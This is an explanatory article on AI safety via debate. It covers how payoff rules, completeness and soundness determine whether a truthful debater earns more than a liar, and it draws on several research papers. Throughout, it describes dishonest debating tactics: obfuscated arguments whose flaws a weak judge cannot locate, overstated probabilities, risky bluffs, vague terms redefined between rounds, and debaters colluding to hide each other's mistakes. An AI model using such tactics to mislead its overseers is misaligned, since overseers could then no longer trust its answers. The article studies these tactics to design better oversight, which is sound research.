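# Rewarding honesty in AI debate: when a truthful debater can expect a positive payoff

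## Debate as a game, and the two guarantees asked of it

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably judge on their own. Two AI systems receive the same question and argue about the answer before a judge, who is weaker than either of them and checks only a small part of the dispute. The verdict sets each debater's payoff, which is used as the reward in training. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate is part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check.

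Training pushes a debater toward whatever brings more reward, so a debate teaches honesty only if its rules reward honesty more than dishonesty. Theorists therefore ask for two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Roughly, completeness means that a debater who is right can expect to do well, and soundness means that a debater who is wrong cannot. Both terms come from the study of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust.

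### A code review as a debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) illustrate the method with a pull request, a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to approve. One model writes a large pull request and a second model reviews it. The reviewer alleges that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding model defends the value by tracing the function through that input. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function, saying that the library doesn't behave as the trace assumes. When the coding model cites the library's documentation, the reviewer answers that the production environment runs a different version.

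At this point the judge can settle the matter by checking which version is installed, without reading the pull request. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the original proposal, compares this arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors know less than the witnesses but may still be able to tell which witness has the better argument.

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each output so that training can make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody can reliably score a pull request of this size directly, but the verdict of a debate can serve as the score. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) compares the situation with AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned Go by playing against itself. No human player could have told AlphaZero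 which move to make next, but checking who won a finished game is easy, and that was enough to train on. In the paper's scheme, the debaters rely on their own knowledge of what a human would say, so the only human work is the judge's few checks. After training, the debate can run without a human, and users accept the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

Researchers have begun to use debate as a reward in practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model acts as the judge. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly. The experiments compare an answer alone, an answer followed by a critique, and an answer followed by a critique and a rebuttal. With a deliberately weakened judge, the version with a rebuttal came close to the accuracy the standard judge reached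 with only a critique.

Theorems about debate describe the game but don't establish whether training will find the best way to play it. OpenAI acknowledged at the outset that self-play had worked well for Go and other games, but that no theory guaranteed it would reach optimal play or correct statements. A proof that honesty is the best strategy therefore shows where training should lead if it succeeds.

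### Strategies and payoffs

In the formal version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave in 2026, the game begins with a yes-or-no question. One debater, Alice, answers it. She then exchanges messages with Bob, who contests her answer, under rules the designer fixed in advance. The judge then scores the exchange with a number V between −1 and +1. Alice receives V and Bob receives −V. The judge, or verifier, can be a person, a model or a mechanical procedure that consults a person at a few points.

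These payoffs make the game zero-sum, since whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Bob therefore has a reason to search for every weakness in Alice's case, and the two have nothing to gain by colluding.

A strategy is a rule for what to say next, given any question and all the messages so far. In training, a strategy is a model, and the available strategies are the models of a given architecture and size. A strategy's expected payoff is its average payoff over all random outcomes, such as which part of an argument is checked or how an inconsistent judge rules. Some theorems also average over the questions.

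An honest debater defends the correct answer and follows the protocol truthfully. The correct answer may be that the claim under debate is false. For example, if the claim is that a pull request leaves the login page's behaviour unchanged, but the pull request does change it, the honest debater answers "false" and argues for that answer. The guarantees ought to cover this debater too. For this reason, the 2026 theorem concerns problems in which a correct "yes" and a correct "no" both have a proof that someone could check, given enough time and access to human judgement. For many practical questions, only one of the two is easy to support. A bug proves that code is faulty once somebody has found it, but showing that code has no bugs may take a long argument.

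### Completeness and soundness

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the two guarantees as probabilities. Alice argues that the claim is true, Bob argues that it is false, and the judge accepts or rejects. The definition uses two numbers, c and s, with c above one half and s below it:

- Completeness c: if the claim is true, the judge accepts an honest Alice with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
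- Soundness s: if the claim is false, an honest Bob holds the probability of acceptance to at most s, whatever Alice does.

A judge can be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim, but is then useless because no correct work gets through. Accepting every claim makes the judge perfectly complete but unsafe, since that lets in all the incorrect work too.

Both lines of the definition protect whichever debater is right. Soundness for the judge means that an honest Bob wins with probability at least 1 − s. The definition deliberately allows the dishonest debater unlimited computation but limits the honest debater to a fixed amount, so a protocol that meets it makes telling the truth easier than lying in a precise sense.

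Turning a winning probability into a payoff takes one line. Let a win pay +1 and a loss −1. A debater who wins with probability c then expects

c × (+1) + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1,

which is positive exactly when c exceeds one half. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, the 2023 protocols reach c = 1 and s = 0, so an honest debater earns +1 every time. Human judgement is less steady than that. For a judge whose answers vary at random, and on the condition that small errors in estimating those answers cannot swing the final result much, the paper proves a completeness of 3/5 and a soundness of 2/5. An honest Alice with a true claim can expect at least +0.2, and an Alice with a false claim can expect at most −0.2 against an honest Bob.

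Repeating the debate increases these small margins. If the payoff depends on the majority verdict of three independent debates, a 0.6 chance of winning becomes 0.648 and the expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.3. More repetitions bring the expected payoff closer to 1 but take more of the judge's time.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) separates two aims of oversight. The first is a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, and the second is a mechanism that catches the model in a falsehood while it is in use. A good reward rule achieves the first aim. Economists call such a rule incentive compatible, meaning that the honest strategy earns the highest reward.

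Debate protocols differ in how strongly they guarantee that honesty gives the best payoff. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning each debater can succeed by following the prescribed honest strategy without knowing what the opponent will do. The 2026 prover-estimator protocol has a weaker guarantee, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob's best reply may depend on that strategy.

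### What the word "positive" adds

A designer needs to know more than that honesty has a positive expected payoff, because the sign of a payoff is not very informative on its own. Suppose the designer changes the rules so that Bob gives Alice half a point at the end of every debate, whoever wins. The game is still zero-sum, and all of Alice's payoffs rise by 0.5, but none of her strategies becomes more attractive relative to the others.

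Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, states the general fact that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes neither the player's best responses nor the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The added amount may even depend on what the opponent does, but not on the player's own choice, so a bonus for announcing "true" would change the incentives while a flat fee would not. The 2023 paper sets each debater's payoff to its probability of winning, so the payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0. By the same fact, doubling each payoff and subtracting 1 makes the game zero-sum without changing the debaters' incentives.

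The table applies the half-point transfer in both directions. Here, Alice can choose which answer to defend and performs exactly at the bounds of 3/5 and 2/5.

| Rule | Alice defends the correct answer | Alice defends the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus 0.5 from Bob | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0.4 |
| The same, minus 0.5 paid to Bob | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.4 |

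The training incentive to give the correct answer is the same in all three rows, even though lying has a positive payoff in the second and honesty has a negative payoff in the third. This is because training depends on the reward gap between honesty and lying, shown in the last column.

An example from Li and colleagues shows that a liar can have a positive expected payoff without any artificial transfer. Alice claims that a majority of the papers in a field support some assumption, and lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the majority claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of her list, are listed wrongly. Bob picks one paper from the list at random and the judge checks it. The check exposes a lying Alice with probability at least 1/4, so if she gets +1 for passing and −1 for failing, her expected payoff from lying can be as high as 0.75 − 0.25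 = +0.5. An honest Alice always passes and earns +1, so lying is still the worse choice. If Alice has to pass three independent checks, the lie succeeds with probability at most 27/64 and its expected payoff drops to about −0.16 or lower.

The gap between the expected rewards for honesty and lying also has to be large enough to learn from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a debate in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob picks one blindly, and the process repeats. With ten subclaims per split and three splits, Bob finds a single hidden flaw once in a thousand debates. Honesty has a higher expected reward than lying under this rule, but a trainer would need about a thousand debates to see the difference once. Multiplying all the rewards by a thousand would not help, because the random variation in the rewards would grow by the same factor.

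The zero point matters when a debater has another option worth zero. Suppose Alice can decline to answer, in which case neither debater receives anything. Under the first row of the table, Alice does well to answer when she is sure of the correct answer and to abstain when she could only argue for a false one. Under the second row, a bluff is worth +0.3, which is better than abstaining. Under the third, even a correct answer is worth less than abstaining, so training would teach Alice to say nothing. A flat transfer is therefore harmless only if it applies to every option, including abstention.

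The other natural baseline is the liar's own payoff. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can hold the payoff of an Alice who answers every question wrongly close to zero, and he can push it lower by using more computation. An honest Alice with a positive payoff therefore does better than the liar, provided her payoff exceeds the small amount the liar can still get. A fixed baseline also helps developers check whether training has succeeded. According to the same paper, Alice's average payoff stays below a known threshold if training fails to find arguments of the kind the protocol can handle.

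The zero-sum rule also limits when an honest debater can expect a positive payoff. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a symmetric game in which both debaters choose their answers at the same time and a coin toss decides who argues first. If both choose the same correct answer and argue equally well, each has an expected payoff of zero. So in a symmetric debate, an honest debater can count on a positive payoff only against an opponent who has the answer wrong. A protocol that guarantees a positive payoff against an honest opponent too must give the debaters different roles, as prover-estimator debate does, and even then the guarantee can hold for only one of them when both are honest. In that protocol, Bob loses a little to Alice even if he judges all her correct claims correctly, and honesty is his best course only because no other estimates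 would lose less.

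## Rewards for winning or losing the whole debate

The simplest reward rule gives no reward until the debate is over. Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following a simple instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a debater maximises its expected payoff by maximising its chance of winning.

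A good argument earns a debater nothing unless it affects the verdict, because the judge doesn't score individual statements. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate follows a single line of objections and replies until it reaches a point the judge can settle, without listing every consideration that bears on the choice.

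### How an honest debater wins

An example from the same paper shows that an honest debater can win such a game even when the question is far too large for the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split the range in half and state how many primes are in each half. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. She says there are four primes up to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many.

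Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. She says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16, and Alice claims there is one prime in each pair. Bob then picks 15 and 16, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Four splits were enough for 16 numbers, and a hundred are enough for about 10^30. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test one number at the end. An honest Alice can't lose, whichever half Bob picks, because all her counts are right. If she gives a false count, at least one half will always have a wrong count too, and Bob wins by picking that half each time. But he has to know which half it is, and for a large range this means counting the primes himself, so the argument assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

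### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues generalise the example using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer only easy questions. If a single debater gives it a solution to check, it can also solve problems in the class NP, which contains problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check, such as a large sudoku.

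Adding a second debater extends the range further. Alice now needs a statement that wins whatever Bob replies, and each additional turn adds another layer of this kind. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, again no faster than a fixed power of that length, the game covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

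The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge program so that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof uses the fact that any such problem can be written as "Alice has a move such that, for every reply by Bob, Alice has a move such that...", ending in a condition that a fast program can check. Alice has a winning strategy if the whole statement is true, and Bob has one if it is false. With optimal play, the debater who is right therefore always earns +1.

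Irving and colleagues describe these arguments only as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Besides unlimited computing power, the result assumes optimal play and a judge who makes no mistakes. It also assumes the designer can choose a judge program to suit the problem, whereas human judges have their own habits. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so if Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may be unable to convince the judge that it's false. The paper leaves open whether people judge well enough for honesty to win.

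The halving method also works for checking a long simulation, as long as each step is fully determined by the one before. But if the steps contain random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely unlikely, which leaves Bob with no single step to attack.

A small experiment in the paper shows how an imperfect judge affects the payoffs. Two debaters see an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a neural network, sees only six pixels that they reveal. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games, for an expected payoff of about +0.78. Without that rule, the liar won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%,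 for a payoff of about +0.49. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the figures approximate optimal play and are weak evidence of how trained debaters would play.

### Gambling and overstatement

Rewarding only the verdict can encourage bad arguments. A Go player who is behind may start a large and risky fight, because losing by more is no worse than losing narrowly. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to take similar risks. Suppose a debater is certain to lose narrowly, with a score of −0.2 from the judge on a scale from −1 to +1. A wild claim would have a 10% chance of raising the score to +0.5 and a 90% chance of lowering it to −0.9. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the gamble improves the debater's expected payoff from −1 to −0.8. If the reward were the score itself, the gamble would lower the expected payoff from −0.2 to −0.76.

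A losing debater may gamble usefully, by looking harder for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or may simply tell a lie that might work. Graded scores would discourage gambles that lower the debater's expected score, but the judge would have to report more than who won.

Win-or-lose rewards also favour overstatement. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), consider a claim with a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever number turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time and expects a payoff of +0.96.

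Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a debater expects to score best by stating the probability it believes. One such rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and each debater's payoff is its own score minus its opponent's. The debater who said 99.99% then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so its expected payoff is about −0.09. The game is still zero-sum, but exaggerating now lowers a debater's expected payoff.

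### How much the judge has to read

The PSPACE result limits the judge to a fast program, but a fast program might still read the entire debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge can inspect and still always reach the right verdict.

Suppose the answer comes from a logic circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or accepts Alice's record. The judge reads which gate Bob chose and the values Alice recorded for its output and two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, so 23 bits are enough for about a million gates.

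Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same trick to the judge's own computation. They show that, for everything debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the previous ones, can take account of at most 2^k positions, so k must be at least log₂(n) if the answer depends on all n bits of the question.

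The payoffs are the same as before, and the judge needs less attention to decide each reward. But the debaters in this model are again all-powerful, and the record Alice writes can be enormous. The saving depends on Bob finding the faulty gate so that the judge doesn't have to search for it.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

If honesty takes far more computing power than lying, trained models may never learn it. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, therefore has to work even when the honest debater has limited computing power and the opponent has unlimited computing power. Its completeness c and soundness s each imply a guaranteed payoff.

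For an honest Alice with a true claim, the guarantee is the 2c − 1 worked out earlier. If the claim is false, an honest Bob wins with probability at least 1 − s, so he expects at least

(1 − s) × (+1) + s × (−1) = 1 − 2s,

which is positive because s is below one half. With a soundness of 2/5 he can count on +0.2, as much as Alice can with a completeness of 3/5.

Soundness here is completeness for the other side. Bob claims that Alice's claim is false, and a verdict against her is a verdict for him, so from his side the completeness is 1 − s and the soundness is 1 − c. Replacing c with 1 − s in the formula 2c − 1 gives his guaranteed payoff, 1 − 2s. Since the game is zero-sum, Alice's payoff from a false claim is at most 2s − 1. Against an honest Bob, she therefore does better with a true claim than with a false one by at least 2(c − s).

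In the protocol for a judge whose answers don't vary, Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking a human at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

An honest Alice wins because all her steps are correct, so Bob can't find a bad one even with unlimited computing power. An honest Bob runs the computation himself and compares his record with Alice's. If her answer is wrong, the two records must differ somewhere. At the first step where they differ, everything before it agrees, so Alice's result can't follow from what came before, and the check exposes her. This takes Bob roughly as much work as computing the answer honestly, however much effort Alice put into the lie. For problems where someone first has to find a solution, the guarantee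 assumes that the honest debater already has one and only needs to justify it.

When human answers vary, Alice also has to predict them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of the research on caffeine and learning, in which Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

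The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it can be very large. For example, if shifting every human answer by one percentage point moves the final result by less than one point, the protocol as written tolerates errors of less than 1/600 in Alice's estimate, and the judge needs on the order of ten million ratings to check it. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants. A practical system could probably offer only weaker guarantees.

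Alice also has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their prover-estimator paper that, in the code-review example, the coding model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a more serious version of the problem. A model may have learned efficient shortcuts from its training data, so that its own reasoning is short but a version people could check is too long to write down.

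### Where recursion breaks

Recursive debate is meant to avoid the need to write out the full argument. Alice gives a short argument in her own terms, Bob disputes one step, and Alice expands only that step into smaller ones. If the short argument has 10,000 steps and each could be expanded into 10,000 smaller ones, the full version has 100 million steps, but the debaters need to write only 20,000.

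Bob may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose x is the product of two large primes that someone picked at random and kept secret. A fast test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but there is no known efficient method for finding its factors, and the RSA encryption system depends on that. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into q intervals and says that none of them contains a factor.

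At most two of these statements are false, and neither debater can tell which. If Bob could pick a wrong interval every time, he could narrow the search to a factor of x, which nobody can do efficiently. So he guesses, Alice divides the chosen interval again, and the debate continues until the judge can check what is left. The judge almost certainly finds no factor there, and Alice wins with a claim that both debaters know is false. Hers is an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

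Changing who wins in such a case doesn't help. If Alice wins unless Bob exposes a flaw, a liar earns almost as much as an honest debater, so soundness fails. If Bob can win just by claiming that there must be a flaw somewhere, he can make the same claim about a long and correct argument, so completeness fails. Under either rule, a debater earns about the same by lying as by being honest, so training on this reward can't teach debaters to be honest.

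Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example alone would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a factor is so hard that failing to find one proves nothing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a related defence, in which Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If she says an interval contains no factor when it does, Bob can prove her wrong because he knows the factors.

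This works only if Bob can produce problems that look like the one under debate and whose answers he secretly knows. That is easy with products of primes, but it isn't always possible. Cryptographic hash functions scramble data so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. If the problem is to find an input that gives a prescribed output, making up a solved example is as hard as solving the original. Alice could also avoid the trap by answering that she doesn't know. Bob would then need to show that his problem and hers are equally hard, and the post gives no general method for that.

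### Obfuscated arguments in human debates

The problem also turned up in debates between people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Two debaters argued over a tricky physics question, one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. For example, one question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

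Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their argument. Later rules therefore made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim in each round, and whoever won the last round won the whole debate. Dishonest debaters then used vague phrases and later gave them whatever meaning was convenient. For example, "the iceberg" could include the air inside it in one round and exclude it in the next. To make opponents commit to a meaning, the rules let a debater question a copy of the opponent that hadn't seen the later rounds.

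Large arguments remained a problem. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question the team had been studying. In their recipe, the debater defends a wrong answer by picking a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends each of these two points in the same way.

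An example from formal logic shows why the flaw becomes so hard to find. Suppose F is false, and nobody can guess better than chance whether A is true. The dishonest debater defends F with two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Both debaters therefore know that exactly one claim is wrong, but neither can tell which. Each further round of splitting claims in the same way doubles their number but still leaves only one wrong, so after ten rounds in total there is one wrong claim among 1,024.

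The judges couldn't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones were long too. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that each had about 30 steps when less than half of the structure was filled in. The debaters' estimates for any single step were never further apart than 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which is a lot to expect of a non-expert.

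This evidence is limited because the 2020 report gives examples but no win rates, and the team had assigned the debaters to look for weaknesses. A reader asked in the comments whether other experts could find the flaws, and was told that the team hadn't tested this systematically. Still, the examples show that ordinary reasoning about floating ice is complicated enough to cause the problem, even without secret primes.

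Barnes and Christiano concluded that the PSPACE result had raised hopes too high. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit by making Alice write out the whole argument.

### Checking subclaims at random

If Bob has no idea where the flaw is, he can only pick subclaims at random, as in the earlier example where he found it once in a thousand debates. With q subclaims per split and d successive splits, a single flaw could be in any of q^d places, and each debate reaches only one of them. Bob therefore exposes the flaw with probability 1/q^d, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues give as the reward gap of naive recursive debate.

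With q = 12 and d = 2, there are 144 places to look, so one debate in 144 exposes the flaw and a lying Alice wins the other 143. If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice always wins. Honesty therefore raises her probability of winning by 1/144, and her expected payoff by 2/144 if a win scores +1 and a loss −1. The liar's expected payoff is 142/144, or about +0.986, compared with +1 for honesty.

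After 144 debates, there is still a 37% chance that none has exposed the flaw. The table shows how quickly the signal weakens as the debate gets deeper, with twelve subclaims at every split.

| Splits (d) | Places where the flaw could be | Liar's expected payoff | Debates needed for a 95% chance of exposing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +0.833 | 35 |
| 2 | 144 | +0.986 | 430 |
| 3 | 1,728 | +0.999 | about 5,200 |
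| 4 | 20,736 | +0.9999 | about 62,000 |

Random checking also cancels the reduction in work that recursion was supposed to bring. A judge who decides 144 debates makes as many checks as going through the whole argument once would take. Barnes and Christiano make the same point about computing power, arguing that anyone with enough of it for that many checks could have the debaters write out their entire arguments and run a model trained to imitate a human checker over every step.

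A lie is easier to expose when the argument is robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Suppose a claim can be false only if at least three of its twelve subclaims are false, and the same holds for each of those subclaims. If the claim is false, a random choice in each round has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. With two splits, Bob exposes the lie in at least one debate in 16, compared with one in 144 for a single hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate also relies on honest arguments being robust in a similar way, but it rewards the debaters in every round.

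## When zero-sum payoffs favour the truth, and payoffs that are not zero-sum

All the rules described so far are zero-sum, but people often run discussions differently. A teacher, for example, may reward both sides for reaching a good answer, or mark both down if the audience leaves confused. Such rules can make human discussions more productive, but several researchers expect them to undermine debate as a safety method.

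### Why designers keep the payoffs opposed

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an example from Vojtěch Kovařík in which a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% and create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but speaking up becomes counterproductive, Kovařík argues, if confusion counts as a loss for both sides.

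Suppose Bob wins half of his debates if he stays silent about the flaw, so silence has an expected payoff of 0. If he mentions it, 10% of his debates end in confusion and he wins 55% of the rest, so he wins 49.5% of all his debates and loses 40.5%. If confusion counts as a draw, his expected payoff from speaking up is 0.495 − 0.405 = +0.09. If each debater instead loses a full point for confusion, it is −0.01, and Bob does slightly better by staying silent.

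A shared penalty gives Bob a reason to hide flaws, but it only keeps him silent if it is large enough. In this example, any penalty above 0.9 points is enough. If the 5% were instead the increase in his chance of winning across all debates, including the confused ones, the penalty would have to be above 2 points, twice the penalty for losing.

Shared rewards cause a similar problem. Kovařík and Carey consider giving both debaters a bonus when both answers seem good. Each debater can then protect the bonus by ignoring the other's mistakes, which Kovařík and Carey describe as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Zero-sum payoffs have a fixed total, so the debaters have no shared bonus to protect.

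Debaters with opposed payoffs can still cooperate to some extent if they disagree about probabilities. Suppose Alice expects a long digression to help her, while Bob expects it to help him. Both will welcome the digression, even though they can't both be right. Two copies of the same model are less likely to disagree in this way.

### Losing two points for a refuted argument

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski reached the opposite conclusion from Kovařík. He wanted debaters to concede when beaten, but under win-or-lose rewards, a debater who has run out of honest arguments may as well try a dishonest one.

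His proposal assumes that every bad argument, and every bad refutation, has a refutation that explains what is wrong with it. The judge scores each turn as it comes, as if nobody were going to answer it. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous statement gets +1, and the opponent gets −2. Conceding, or saying something unconvincing, scores 0. The debate has some chance of stopping after each turn.

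In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks two AI systems what to do with it. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat where pets aren't allowed, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The judge finds this convincing, so the second system gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge finds this convincing too, so the first system gets +1 and the second gets −2. The second system then concedes. Both finish on −1, so the game is not zero-sum.

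Suppose the second system could have continued with a false but convincing reply. The bluff would earn 1 point immediately. If the debate went on, the first system would expose the bluff, and the second would lose 2 points. With a probability p that the debate stops right after the bluff, its expected value is

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.

For p = 0.1 this is −0.8, so conceding is better. If the penalty were only 1 point, as in a zero-sum version, the bluff would be worth 1 − (1 − p) = p, or +0.1. Bluffing would then always be worth trying, because the debate might stop before anyone could answer. Scores in this scheme also accumulate, so a debater who has already lied gains nothing by defending the lie.

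The larger penalty also discourages honest objections. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. Bob can refute it truthfully, and his refutation convinces the judge with probability a. With probability b, Alice then answers with a false refutation that also convinces the judge. Bob's expected gain is a − 2b, ignoring the chance of an early stop, so he gains by objecting only if a is more than twice b. As Demski put it, lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. Otherwise, Bob does better to concede, which leaves Alice's lie unchallenged.

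Rohin Shah made this objection in the comments on the essay. He thought the outcome was worse than in a zero-sum debate, where the second debater would at least have a reason to keep objecting. He also argued that if every argument, true or false, has a convincing refutation, no scoring rule can single out honesty, because the game looks the same to honest and dishonest debaters. The penalty of 2 points therefore doesn't help in that case. If dishonest replies eventually run out, and the debate is long enough to reach that point, the honest debater has the last word and wins under ordinary zero-sum scoring, without the penalty.

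Demski later added a note to the essay calling his analysis "pretty weird" and conceding that he had given little reason to prefer payoffs that aren't zero-sum. He still hoped that dishonest refutations would be harder to find during training, even if they always exist. That would help honest debaters, but not because of the scoring rule.

The essay had already pointed out that when both debaters are honest, the second concedes at once, so neither gets much practice at exposing lies. A trainer would also struggle to tell whether the second debater conceded because it agreed or to avoid losing points.

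One supposed advantage of the scheme is that both debaters can be honest. If researchers had a tool that detected lying inside a neural network, they could penalise lies during training. In a debate where one side has to oppose the correct answer, the penalty would always fall on that side. But zero-sum payoffs don't require one side to oppose the correct answer. Shah noted that when debaters choose their answers at the same time, both can be expected to be honest under zero-sum rules too.

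### Zero-sum debates in which the truth loses

Opposed payoffs give Bob a reason to attack Alice's answer, but they don't ensure that the judge sees enough to recognise the right one. Kovařík and Carey show this with a simple model called feature debate, in which the world is a list of facts and the question depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing one fact at a time until each has revealed N. They can't usefully lie about a fact, because the judge would check it if the opponent objected.

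The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly and finishes with an estimate e. If Alice answered x and Bob answered y, her payoff is

|e − y| − |e − x|,

and Bob's is the same number with the opposite sign. A debater therefore does well by being closer than the opponent to what the judge ends up believing, whether or not that is true.

Suppose the question is whether a piece of software passed all four of its safety tests. It did, but the judge initially gives it a 50% chance of having passed each test, independently of the others. Alice answers 1, Bob answers 0, and each may reveal two facts. Alice reveals that the software passed two of the tests, and Bob reveals two facts unrelated to the tests. The judge puts the chance that the software passed the other two tests at 1/4, so Alice's payoff is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. She loses even though her answer is correct and neither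 debater has said anything false.

The table shows how her payoff changes with the number of facts each debater may reveal.

| Facts per debater | Judge's final estimate | Payoff for the true answer | Payoff for the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

If each debater can reveal four facts, Alice can settle the question without Bob's help. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that if the answer depends on at most N facts and each debater can reveal N, the best strategy is to give the true answer. If the debaters can reveal even one fact fewer, the judge can end up as wrong as possible, for example when the judge started out almost certain that each fact was false.

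The judge in this model draws no conclusions from a debater's choice of facts. A more suspicious judge would wonder why Bob didn't name a test that the software had failed. Kovařík and Carey suggest extending the model so that debaters can make broad claims and are held to them. The protocols in the previous section already work like this. Alice could claim that the software passed all four tests, and Bob would have to name one that it failed, so a single check would be enough.

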